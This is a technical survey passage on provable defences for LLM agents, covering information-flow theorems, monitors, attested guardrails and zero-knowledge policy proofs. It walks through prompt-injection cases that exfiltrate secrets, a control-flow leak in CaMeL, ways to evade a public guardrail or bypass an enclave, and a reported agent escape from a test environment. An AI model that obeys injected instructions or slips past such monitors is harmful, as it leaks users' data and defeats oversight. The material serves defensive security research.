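*Noninterference*, which compares two runs, also covers attacks that nobody has tried. If two runs of the refund agent differ only in the customer's private fraud score, the customer must see the same thing both times. For all runs *r*₁ and *r*₂,

Pub(*r*₁) = Pub(*r*₂) ⇒ Obs(*r*₁) = Obs(*r*₂),

where Pub is the public input, including everything the attacker wrote, and Obs is what the attacker observes. There is a matching property for trust: if only the untrusted input changes, the trusted actions must stay the same.

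Language models generate text partly at random, and two runs with identical inputs can differ, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Garby and colleagues do this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code the model has just written. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model generates during the run. The theorem tolerates one kind of leak, through whether a run finishes. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each visible outcome under two different secrets. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or a label check halts them. The theorem says that some ω with a total of at most 1 satisfies

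μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every visible outcome *q*.

Suppose the agent replies "paid" with probability 0.9 when the fraud score is low, and otherwise halts without finishing. When the score is high, it may reply "paid" with probability 0.7 and otherwise halt without finishing. It may not reply "paid" with probability 0.7 and "under review" with probability 0.2, because ω would then have to total at least 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 in the permitted case. If every run finishes, the two distributions are identical.

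The proofs are written in Lean, and so is the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model. Garby and colleagues believe it is the first agent program with machine-checked security theorems about the code that actually runs. The theorems treat the model as a black box, so they hold however badly it behaves, provided someone labels the incoming data correctly.

Real tasks often need an exception. A user might ask the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, which requires the agent to trust data from the web. LLMbda has an explicit command, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that no use of `endorse` can leak secrets, though the command does weaken the guarantee about trust, by design.

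Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, writes its program and any endorsements before it sees outside data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both with endorsement available. Removing endorsement for the other two models lowered completion from 75% to 62.5% for one and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other. With 16 tasks, the confidence intervals are about 20 points either way, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without its checks could easily be due to chance.

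### Leaks through control flow

A secret can escape without ever being copied into a message. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL is open to a trick that researchers have known for decades. Adapted to the shop's fraud score, it looks like this:

```
flagged = True
tmp = True
if score > 80: tmp = False
if tmp: flagged = False
if flagged: send_email(outsider, "high risk")
```

Suppose the score is 90. The third line sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. The fourth line does nothing, so `flagged` stays true and keeps its public label. The last line then sends the email based on a condition that appears to be public. If the score is 50, no email goes out, so the outsider learns which side of 80 the score is on. This leak happens because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it runs, and here the information is in the branch it skips. LLMbda prevents the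 equivalent leak by halting any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

CaMeL has another leak outside its interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. A one-bit leak is tolerable, and LLMbda's theorem also allows it, but nothing tracks the loop, so an attacker can repeat the attack until they have the whole secret.

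FIDES deliberately allows this kind of leak. Its guarantee, *explicit secrecy*, applies to each path through the program separately, without comparing paths. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls on one path. If two databases *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also differ only in their secrets.

If the agent replies "paid" or "under review" depending on the fraud score, it satisfies explicit secrecy because each reply is fixed public text, even though the choice of reply reveals the score. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would in effect prohibit any publicly visible call after any call that might read a secret. They argue that explicit secrecy, together with rules on single runs, stops most practical injections, which try to send the data itself. That trade-off seems reasonable for documents and passwords,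 but less so for secrets that are only a bit or two long.

### Why noninterference rejects useful agents

Noninterference for trust requires the refund agent to make the same refund whether the email reports a scratched lamp or asks about opening hours, so any useful refund agent violates it.

The secrecy version has the same problem. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability. An attacker can get this private information by sending a meeting request, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user set it up to do.

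The traditional remedy is *declassification*, in which someone writes down what the program may release. For the assistant, the rule might be "the calendar, to anyone who asks for a meeting". Someone has to write such a policy for every task, and it has the same specification gap as any other policy.

Štorek and colleagues measure information flow instead of forbidding it, estimating in bits how strongly each part of a prompt influences an output. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden demand for a recommendation and a $200,000 salary. That demand contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's instructions and 16 from everything else. They prove in Lean that the measure bounds the true flow for small changes around a given prompt. Replacing an honest CV with an injected one is too large a change for the proof to cover, so the measure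 is more useful for detecting attacks than for ruling them out.

### Relative security

Dongol proposes a standard that depends on the task. It compares the real agent with a hypothetical *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

A leak here is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart because some input of theirs leads to different observations depending on which secret is the real one. If the attacker can tell a pair apart using the real agent, they must also be able to tell it apart using the reference agent, though possibly with a different input.

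Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent's plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's server with the account number in the address. If the model follows it, the attacker can read the number in the server's log. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this leak is new and Alice's agent fails. In *Fenced Summariser*, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email, which is called a *fence*. The injected call then fails silently, and the attacker sees nothing from either agent.

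*Meeting Reply* is the calendar assistant. The attacker sends an email that isn't a meeting request and says "send your calendar". The model obeys, although Alice never authorised this. Dongol still counts the agent as secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. In *Reset Code*, the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and the injection asks for that as well. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so the assistant fails.

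Dongol points out a weakness in this definition. Suppose an agent's task is to tell callers whether their guess at a four-digit PIN is right, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The definition counts this as secure because, for any two PINs, the attacker could have told them apart by guessing one. But an ordinary guess reveals only whether it is right, while the injection reveals all four digits. A stricter version, *uniform* relative security, excludes this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowing the secret.

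### Where to put the fence

Timing decides whether a fence works. Dongol compares three agents whose plans withdraw the send tool themselves, by calling a lock.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injection can still send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Email, lock, secret | Data left in memory from earlier sessions |
| Early Fence | Lock before the email | Nothing |

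An injected call can come at any time after the agent reads the email, and the agent may already know something worth stealing. A lock placed just before the agent reads the secret, as in Middle Fence, may therefore come too late.

Approvals can fail in a similar way. In *Tool Approval*, Alice's approval of a reply lets the next send call through, whatever it contains. An injected call can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply she approved. In *Call Approval*, she approves the exact message, so an injection can at most send that message for her. The shop's formula has the safer form, since approved(*o*, *r*, *c*) specifies the order, the amount and the card. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn something, because the injected call sends the approved message one step early if the private data happens to equal it.

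### The fence theorem

Dongol's main theorem extends the result for Fenced Summariser to every plan, provided that the fence covers every tool an injection can call, is in place by the first untrusted read, and never gives a tool back, even on trusted input. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so when it obeys can't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.

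Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure on every finite run, including in the uniform sense, against an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages it receives. This holds even if the model otherwise follows any injected instruction and puts any secret it has into an injected call.

The proof compares the two agents running side by side. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. All other steps come from the plan, so both agents take them together and get the same answers from the monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both.

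An agent that works through an inbox runs indefinitely and needs its tools restored for each new email. Dongol extends the theorem to this case, assuming that the model can't keep following injected instructions forever and that the monitor restores the tools only in a new session without the old emails in its context. In *Stale Loop*, the tools are restored while the previous email is still in the context, and the agent leaks information.

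The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. A difference in the number of messages therefore doesn't count as a leak, although a real attacker could count them. The deployed software must also match the theorem's assumptions. A trusted interpreter has to run the plan, every call and every untrusted read has to go through the monitor, the attacker must not be able to see refusals, and a fresh session must erase what the model retained. Outsiders must also be unable to add content to sources that the plan treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts anyone's invitations.

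Besides the theorem, Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the answer depends on what the attacker sees or how the model behaves. Most of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example. Two of the cases imitate CaMeL's labels. One is secure but also refuses the honest reply. In the other, the program sends the attacker a harmless 1 or 0, and an injected answer makes the choice depend on the user's private notes. Dongol doesn't model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is intended to close this channel. No way of marking untrusted text for the model makes an agent secure unless one assumes that the model respects the marks.

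The Isabelle/HOL development spans 89 files and covers the whole theory and every verdict. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle checked every proof, and Dongol reports comparing the definitions and theorems with the paper by hand.

### Outside the theorem

For a refund desk, the theorem's exclusions matter more than the theorem itself. It doesn't cover the $10,000 refund, because that refund leaks nothing. It also doesn't cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every call as it goes, so there is no fixed plan and no reference agent to compare it with. Finally, it excludes tools whose replies depend on the query. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine could read private data in the agent's query and choose a reply based on it.

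A monitor that denies every call passes trivially, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and is just as useless. A fence around the refund tool would be nearly as restrictive, because the agent couldn't refund anyone after reading the customer's email.

Tightening a monitor can turn a secure agent into an insecure one. Suppose the plan sends a report to an outsider, and an injection can leak the same report by fetching a web address that contains it. The agent is relatively secure, since the outsider gets the report anyway. If the shop withdraws the send tool, the reference agent stops disclosing the report but the injected fetch can still leak it, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

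### Origin and authority in PACE

Li and colleagues propose PACE, a system that works with the ordinary agent loop and doesn't need a fixed plan. It runs two checks on each tool call just before the call executes. A *path check* keeps a graph of where each value came from, and looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it looks for the least disruptive way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call. An *effect check* compares what the call would do with what an authenticated request has authorised, including the operation, resource, budget and expiry date. The shop's ticket system might authorise one refund of up to $30 on order 5512, and nothing in the customer's email could raise that limit.

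Li and colleagues prove that if both checks pass and the program carries out the cut as specified, no route in the graph can complete at that call. They say this is not noninterference. The graph omits whatever the tools don't declare, and the search for copied secrets misses data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split.

The theorem also covers a stricter system than the tested one. In the certified version, a call that the path check blocks stays blocked. The tested version can restore such a call if the effect check approves it, and can repair some calls without checking them again. A restored call is still authorised but can lose the separation that the path theorem guarantees.

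Their ablation study shows why they made this compromise. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, an agent without PACE completed 76.8% of tasks and let 37.4% of attacks through. The path check alone stopped every attack but reduced completion to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, with 64.6% completion, and the full system reached 67.2%. On the AgentDyn cases, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Tracking origins alone leads to the same taint explosion as cautious labels, and the agent recovers most of the lost tasks only when the system also takes into account what the user authorised.

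In the full benchmark runs, the tested version let through between 0% and 8.1% of attacks in AgentDojo's worst category, depending on the model, and completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent. But on the AgentDyn sample, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search for attacks on 30 targets outside the agent's authority. The search succeeded on 21 targets with no defence and on none with PACE, though with so few targets the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11.4% at the 95% confidence level.

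## Showing an outsider that the check ran, with trusted hardware

The shop can watch its own monitor block a $10,000 refund, but a customer or a bank has only the shop's word that the monitor was running. The shop's logs aren't independent evidence, because the shop writes them itself. Several systems therefore run the check in a protected part of a machine, where the shop can't interfere with it, and have the hardware or its platform sign a statement of what ran there.

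### What a signed log shows

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for agents. Each entry holds the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level. A chain of hashes links the entries, and signatures are optional. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, build a similar chain. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, the chain value after that entry is

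*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where ‖ means "followed by" and *c*₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the second of three entries records a $10,000 refund, and a clerk later changes it to $149. This changes *m*₂ and therefore *c*₂ and *c*₃. An auditor who kept the old *c*₃ can detect the change by recomputing the chain. But *c*₃ doesn't show who wrote the log because, as Duddu and colleagues point out, anyone can compute a consistent chain for a forged log. A signature on *c*₃ shows whose key signed it. The shop holds that key, though, so it can rewrite all three entries and sign the new chain without being detected, unless someone outside has kept the old *c*₃.

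A log can also be false from the start. Suppose the shop switches off its monitor during a busy week, but its software still writes "monitor: allowed" beside every refund. The chain is consistent and the signature is valid, because nobody has altered the log. A signature therefore can't by itself demonstrate that the recorded behaviour is what actually happened. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, call that demonstration essential.

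Keeping the signing key in hardware helps a little, because it makes the key hard to steal. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a set of requirements for software that governs agents, prohibits software-only signing keys at one of its stricter levels. But any program with permission to use a hardware key can still have a false entry signed, so the hardware also needs to establish which program is requesting the signature.

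### Remote attestation, step by step

A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a machine that hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. Phones use one to guard fingerprint checks and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to graphics processors, where large models run.

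Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what is running in such an area, or *enclave*. As IETF's *RFC 9334* explains, it typically starts from a "root of trust", a component that provides the device's identity and helps establish whether the other components are trustworthy. Jin and colleagues, whose Proof-of-Guardrail system attests that a named check ran, describe a procedure that would work like this for a refund check:

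1. **Measure.** As the platform loads the public program *f*, which contains the check, it computes a hash *m* of the program. Changing one line of code changes *m*.
2. **Run.** The program takes the customer's request *x* and, if needed, a private input *s*, and produces a reply *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. **Hash the input and output.** The program computes *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
4. **Sign.** The platform signs *m* and *d* together, with a key that the shop can't read.
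5. **Verify.** The customer checks the signature against the platform's published certificate. They then compute *m* from the published program and *d* from their own copy of the request and reply, and compare both with the signed values.

If everything matches, the customer knows that *f* ran on their request and produced that reply. But the platform doesn't check that *d* is correct. It signs whatever value *f* supplies, so someone has to read the source code to confirm that *f* hashes the real request and reply.

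The platform computes *m* when it loads the program, so if an attacker exploits a bug in *f* an hour later, *m* stays the same and the attestations remain valid. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as foundational to confidential computing, but notes that continuous attestation of a running program is still largely undefined. The risk of an undetected exploit is another reason to keep the monitor small enough for people to verify.

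### Proof-of-Guardrail

A shop may be willing to publish its guardrail but not its agent, whose prompts are a trade secret. Jin and colleagues therefore separate the two. A public *wrapper program* contains the guardrail and its settings, and the platform measures it. The wrapper then loads the private agent as the secret input *s*. It also runs a local server, which is the agent's only route to a language model. On that server, the guardrail inspects every input, tool call and output. Customers can then verify that the guardrail ran, without being shown the agent's prompts.

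The implementation is for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the model and Nitro Enclaves as the hardware. In the demonstration, the agent answers messages on Telegram, and anyone chatting with it can ask for an attestation. Ordinary code appends the full attestation to the reply, so the model can't make one up.

Jin and colleagues tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes, so the tests are good evidence that the software works but little evidence of how it would handle more sophisticated attacks.

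The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. The enclave made everything slower, partly because its traffic has to pass through network proxies.

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply, same dataset | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
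| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply, same dataset | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Times varied a lot from message to message, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took about 5. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the $0.0104 machine that could run the agent without it, mainly because the whole guardrail system, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in memory. Over a 30-day month, the two machines cost about $138 and $7.50. A busy refund desk could easily afford the more expensive one, and Jin and colleagues present trusted hardware as a much cheaper alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

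The demonstration proves less than the full design would, because its attestation covers the reply but not the user's message. A shop could take a genuine reply of "Yes, your refund is approved" from one conversation and show it to a customer who had asked about something else. Including the message, *x*, in the hash, as the design allows, would expose the swap.

Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a service the wrapper reached over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper was programmed to send the text there and act on the answer, but not that Llama Guard produced that answer. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the customer still has to decide whether to trust the service.

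### Forty-six unsafe items with valid attestations

Even when the right guardrail runs on the right text, it can be wrong. Llama Guard caught about 54 of every 100 unsafe items (a *recall* of 0.54). The other 46 or so would pass with a valid attestation that the guardrail had run. About 41 of every 100 items it flagged as unsafe were harmless (a *precision* of 0.59). Loki did better but still missed 19% of the non-factual items. A guardrail that looks for prompt injections can make the same kinds of errors, and its attestation would still be valid.

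Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test their own copy until they find wording that it misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail in this way and then shows users the proof. The private agent could also attack the wrapper from inside, for instance by running commands in the enclave to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the private part to contain only prompts, not executable code, and fixing any vulnerabilities in the wrapper.

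Because of these weaknesses, Jin and colleagues warn against calling the result a proof of safety. They advise users to insist on guardrails that meet the community's best practice, but establishing which ones do will require shared benchmarks and published attacks. This advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the work of judging safety to people other than the customer.

The refund desk could avoid much of this problem if its wrapper checked the formula instead of running a model, because an exact check has no recall to measure. If the wrapper attests that it allowed a $149 refund, then the refund satisfied the formula for the values the wrapper read, though those values could be false.

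### KNOX records which kind of check decided

Some rules can't be reduced to a formula, so a real system may need both exact checks and a judging model. Duddu and colleagues built KNOX, which uses both and records which one produced each verdict. They designed it for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which authorities observe an AI system before it reaches the market. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one, and the authority must provide written proof of what happened there.

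KNOX runs inside Intel and NVIDIA enclaves and divides the work much as CaMeL does:

- A *planner* model reads only the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order. KNOX attests this list, along with the rules that apply to it.
- An *executor* model reads tool results, including any injected text, and proposes calls. A monitor allows a call only if the hash of its tool and arguments matches the next expected call and the other rules permit it.
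- The monitor adds every call and verdict to a hash-chained graph. A single hardware attestation covers the whole graph, so several regulators can verify it separately without trusting each other. Without that attestation, they can treat a consistent graph only as the record of an unfinished run.

Code applies exact rules to the order of calls, the operating-system functions they use, and any time limits or stop signals. A language model judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law, based on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which the data is shared. For example, a hospital may send lab results to an insurer for payment, but sending them to a marketing company could be illegal.

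In simulated tasks where tools returned placeholder answers, the exact checks made no mistakes with any of three executor models. The judging model blocked every non-compliant disclosure by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third. It allowed between 90% and 96% of compliant disclosures. Duddu and colleagues say that they measured the judge's accuracy but did not prove it. The hardware signs wrong verdicts as well as right ones, but the attestation lets a regulator confirm which judge ran and then test the same model on other cases.

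The monitor also can't see what a tool does internally. Alone, it stopped 74 of 100 attempts to use forbidden operating-system functions, and it stopped all 100 when combined with Linux filters that restrict which functions and files the agent may use. But the hardware attestation doesn't directly show that those filters are installed, which Duddu and colleagues leave to future work. Elsewhere they claim that a verifier can confirm the operating system enforced the policy, which is more than the current attestation supports.

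A hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds, and all the checks and records together add less than 1% to the running time. This excludes the overhead of using enclaves, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks. Jin and colleagues' figure of 25% to 38% includes the enclave and its network proxies, so it isn't comparable to the figure of less than 1%.

KNOX would work poorly for the refund agent. The planner has to predict every argument exactly, but the agent learns the $30 allowance for a scratched lamp only when it looks up the order. A plan written beforehand would contain the wrong amount or none, so the monitor would block the legitimate refund. Duddu and colleagues accept that some legitimate actions will be blocked because the sandbox is meant for observing the agent. They suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay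 below a limit before approving deployment. A low share could also mean that nobody attacked the agent very hard.

### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

If every vendor attests its agents differently, a bank has to learn a new format for each one. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a single signed record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE.

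The sample record on PyPI's *TRACE* page shows what the format contains. The right-hand column applies it to the shop.

| Part of the record | What it contains | What the shop's bank would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights | Who computed the hash, if another company hosts the model |
| Runtime | The hardware platform and the program's measurement | Whether the program has exploitable bugs |
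| Policy | A hash of the policy files, their version and whether the system enforced them | Whether the policy limits total refunds or only each refund |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether the label is correct |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and their number | What the calls were, which requires the transcript itself |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the evidence | Whether to trust that verifier |

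The record also covers how the software was built and links to a public registry that only allows additions. The page describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways.

The vendors claim more than these fields can show. OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive saying "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." A TRACE record can show that a particular checker applied a particular policy to the calls that reached it. If the agent also made a payment with a spare payment key, the transcript wouldn't include it. OPAQUE cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, as evidence that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, but a transcript of tool calls would have recorded the break-out only if the agents' unexpected route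 also went through the attested checker.

The case for keeping the checker in an enclave is more convincing. cMCP, TRACE's reference implementation, checks tool calls against policies written in Cedar. As PyPI's *cMCP* page explains, software alone can't guarantee that the policy on disk is the one that ran. If the checker and its policy are inside an enclave, an administrator can't swap in a looser policy unnoticed. But the Agentic AI Foundation, to which TRACE's developers plan to submit the specification, warns that evidence from an enclave doesn't prove the policy is the right one.

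It is also too early to judge how widely companies will use TRACE. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its reference library in ten weeks, but download counts don't show how many companies run the software. The announcements originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition.

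### Trusting the chip maker and the host

In all these systems, the customer trusts whoever controls the signing key. With Nitro Enclaves, that is Amazon, which also owns the machine. Jin and colleagues point out that a developer who already rents from Amazon doesn't need another outside auditor. With Intel's or AMD's enclaves, the customer trusts the chip maker and, in principle, doesn't need to trust the company hosting the machine.

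This holds only while the hardware's secrets stay protected. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and two 2024 attacks on TDX, TDXdown and Heckler. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode (the processor's low-level instructions) on AMD machines that use SEV-SNP. Vendors can often fix software flaws with updates, and a verifier can refuse attestations from machines without those updates.

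Physical attacks are harder to deal with. In October 2025, weeks after two related attacks, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes how they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of these keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, and that the equipment cost less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* also shows that an attacker could use extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors and run AI workloads without an enclave.

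The attack requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories. AMD's advisory, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop physical attacks. According to SC Media, Intel doesn't intend to issue any either. This is consistent with what the companies promised, but it means the verifier can't expect an update to fix the problem.

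Someone who extracts the attestation key from the machine that runs the refund agent can skip the monitor and still sign a statement containing the monitor's correct measurement and the hash of any request and reply. A customer's checks of the signature, the measurement and the hash will all pass.

Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's threat model. They say its security properties would apply once manufacturers have defended against recent physical attacks, but Intel's and AMD's replies suggest that the companies may not do this for their current chips.

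How far a customer can rely on an attestation therefore depends on who has physical access to the server. The attestation is supposed to stop the shop from lying about its monitor, but a shop that keeps the server in its own office has the physical access the attack requires. If a large cloud company keeps the server in a guarded building, the shop lacks that access, and the cloud company has little reason to forge evidence about one shop's refunds. But the customer then has to trust the cloud company, and chip makers designed enclaves to make trusting the host unnecessary.

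## Proving a policy check in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the data it concerns, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently rather than on trusted hardware. Suppose an outside auditor wants to confirm that a refund the shop paid without approval was at most $200, but should not see what the customer bought or returned. The proof can show that the refund was within the limit without revealing those details or the exact amount.

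If the auditor is allowed to see the amount, they can just compare it with 200. The method is useful only when something has to stay hidden from the auditor, such as the amount, the policy or the weights of a guardrail model.

### Committing to a hidden amount

The secret values that make a statement true are its *witness*. Here they are the refund *v* and a random number *r*. The shop first has to fix *v*, so that it can't use one amount in the proof and another later. It does this with a *commitment*, a piece of data that fixes a value without revealing it. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, is

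*C* = *v*G + *r*H.

G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve, and *v*G means G added to itself *v* times. The group has a prime number *q* of elements, so multiples wrap around after *q*, like hours on a clock.

The commitment hides *v* completely. For any other amount *v*′, some *r*′ gives the same *C*, so *C* fits every amount equally well. But the shop can't find that *r*′ in practice. If it could, it could also calculate

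H = ((*v* − *v*′)/(*r*′ − *r*)) G,

which is how many times to add G to itself to get H. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it in the groups that cryptographers use.

### A range proof for $149

To show that *v* is at most 200, the shop sets *d* = 200 − *v* and proves that *v* and *d* both lie between 0 and 255. The auditor works out the commitment to *d* without the shop's help:

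*D* = 200G − *C* = (200 − *v*)G − *r*H = *d*G + (−*r*)H.

*D* is a Pedersen commitment to *d* with randomness −*r*, so the shop can't substitute a more convenient value of *d*.

| Refund *v* | *d* = 200 − *v* | Is *v* between 0 and 255? | Is *d* between 0 and 255? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| 210 | −10, which wraps around to *q* − 10 | Yes | No |
| −50 | 250 | No | Yes |

For a $210 refund, *d* becomes *q* − 10, a number with more than 70 digits in the groups normally used. The last row shows why the proof must also cover *v*. A refund of −$50 would charge the customer, but it would pass a test on *d* alone. If both values are in range, their sum is at most 510, far below *q*, so nothing has wrapped around and *v* is at most 200.

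The simplest way to prove that *v* lies between 0 and 255 is to write it with eight binary digits. For example, 149 = 128 + 16 + 4 + 1. The shop commits to each digit *b* as *b*G + *s*H, with a fresh random *s*. The auditor multiplies these commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and checks that they add up to *C*. The shop must then show that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If the digit is 0, its commitment equals *s*H. If it is 1, the commitment minus G equals *s*H. So the shop has to prove that it knows an *s* that satisfies one of these two equations.

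### Proving that you know a secret

The building block is a *Schnorr proof*, which shows that someone knows the secret exponent *x* behind a public number *y* = *g*ˣ. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, using arithmetic modulo 23 with *g* = 2, *x* = 7 and *y* = 13.

1. The prover picks a random number, *w* = 3, and sends *a* = 2³ = 8.
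2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. The prover replies with *z* = *w* + *ex* = 38, which reduces to 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier checks that *g*ᶻ = *a* · *y*ᵉ. Both sides equal 9.

Someone who doesn't know *x* could have written down the same numbers by choosing *z* = 5 and *e* = 5 first and then calculating that *a* must be 8. The verifier therefore learns nothing about *x*. A proof is *zero knowledge* when the verifier could have simulated everything it saw without the secret. The exchange is still convincing because the prover had to send *a* before seeing the challenge. A cheating prover who guesses the challenge has a 1 in 11 chance of being right in this tiny group, and essentially none in a real one.

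For each binary digit, the shop fakes the proof of the false equation by choosing that equation's challenge in advance, and proves the true equation honestly. The two challenges must add up to the one the verifier sends, so the shop can fake at most one of the two proofs.

### Tying a proof to one refund

Waiting for a challenge each time would be awkward, so most systems use the *Fiat–Shamir method*, in which the prover computes the challenge as a hash of the statement and its first message. The prover can't predict the hash, so it substitutes well for a random challenge. The prover can also include other facts in the hash to tie the proof to one occasion.

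Gopalakrishna's gateway does this for agents that need to prove something to each other:

1. The gateway issues a context for the request. It contains a number used only once (a *nonce*), the rule and its version, a reference to the action, the identities of both agents, and the time.
2. A small program beside the data fetches the amount, commits to it and produces the proof. It hashes the context before anything else.
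3. The gateway recomputes the challenge from the context and checks the proof.
4. It adds the commitment, the proof's hash and the result to a hash-chained log, which never contains the amount.

If a fraudster copies a proof from order 5512 and attaches it to order 5513, the gateway hashes the new order number and gets a different challenge, so the check fails. In the small example, changing *e* from 5 to 6 leaves the left side at 9 but changes the right side to 2. An old nonce or an outdated policy version also changes the challenge. As in the design by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, each proof works only once.

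A hijacked agent might try to replace the $200 limit with one of $2 billion. The gateway therefore reads its rules from a registry and accepts a rule only if the people in charge of policy have signed it. It checks the signature every time it reads a rule.

### What one predicate costs

The gateway compresses its range proofs with Bulletproofs, which grow very slowly in size as the range widens. The figures below come from a single run on one virtual processor.

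| Range | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (0 to 255) | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| 16 bits | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms |
| 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |

A shop that counts in cents needs the 16-bit version, because $200 is 20,000 cents. By comparison, the digit-by-digit method takes 191 milliseconds to prove even an 8-bit range and produces a 7.1-kilobyte proof.

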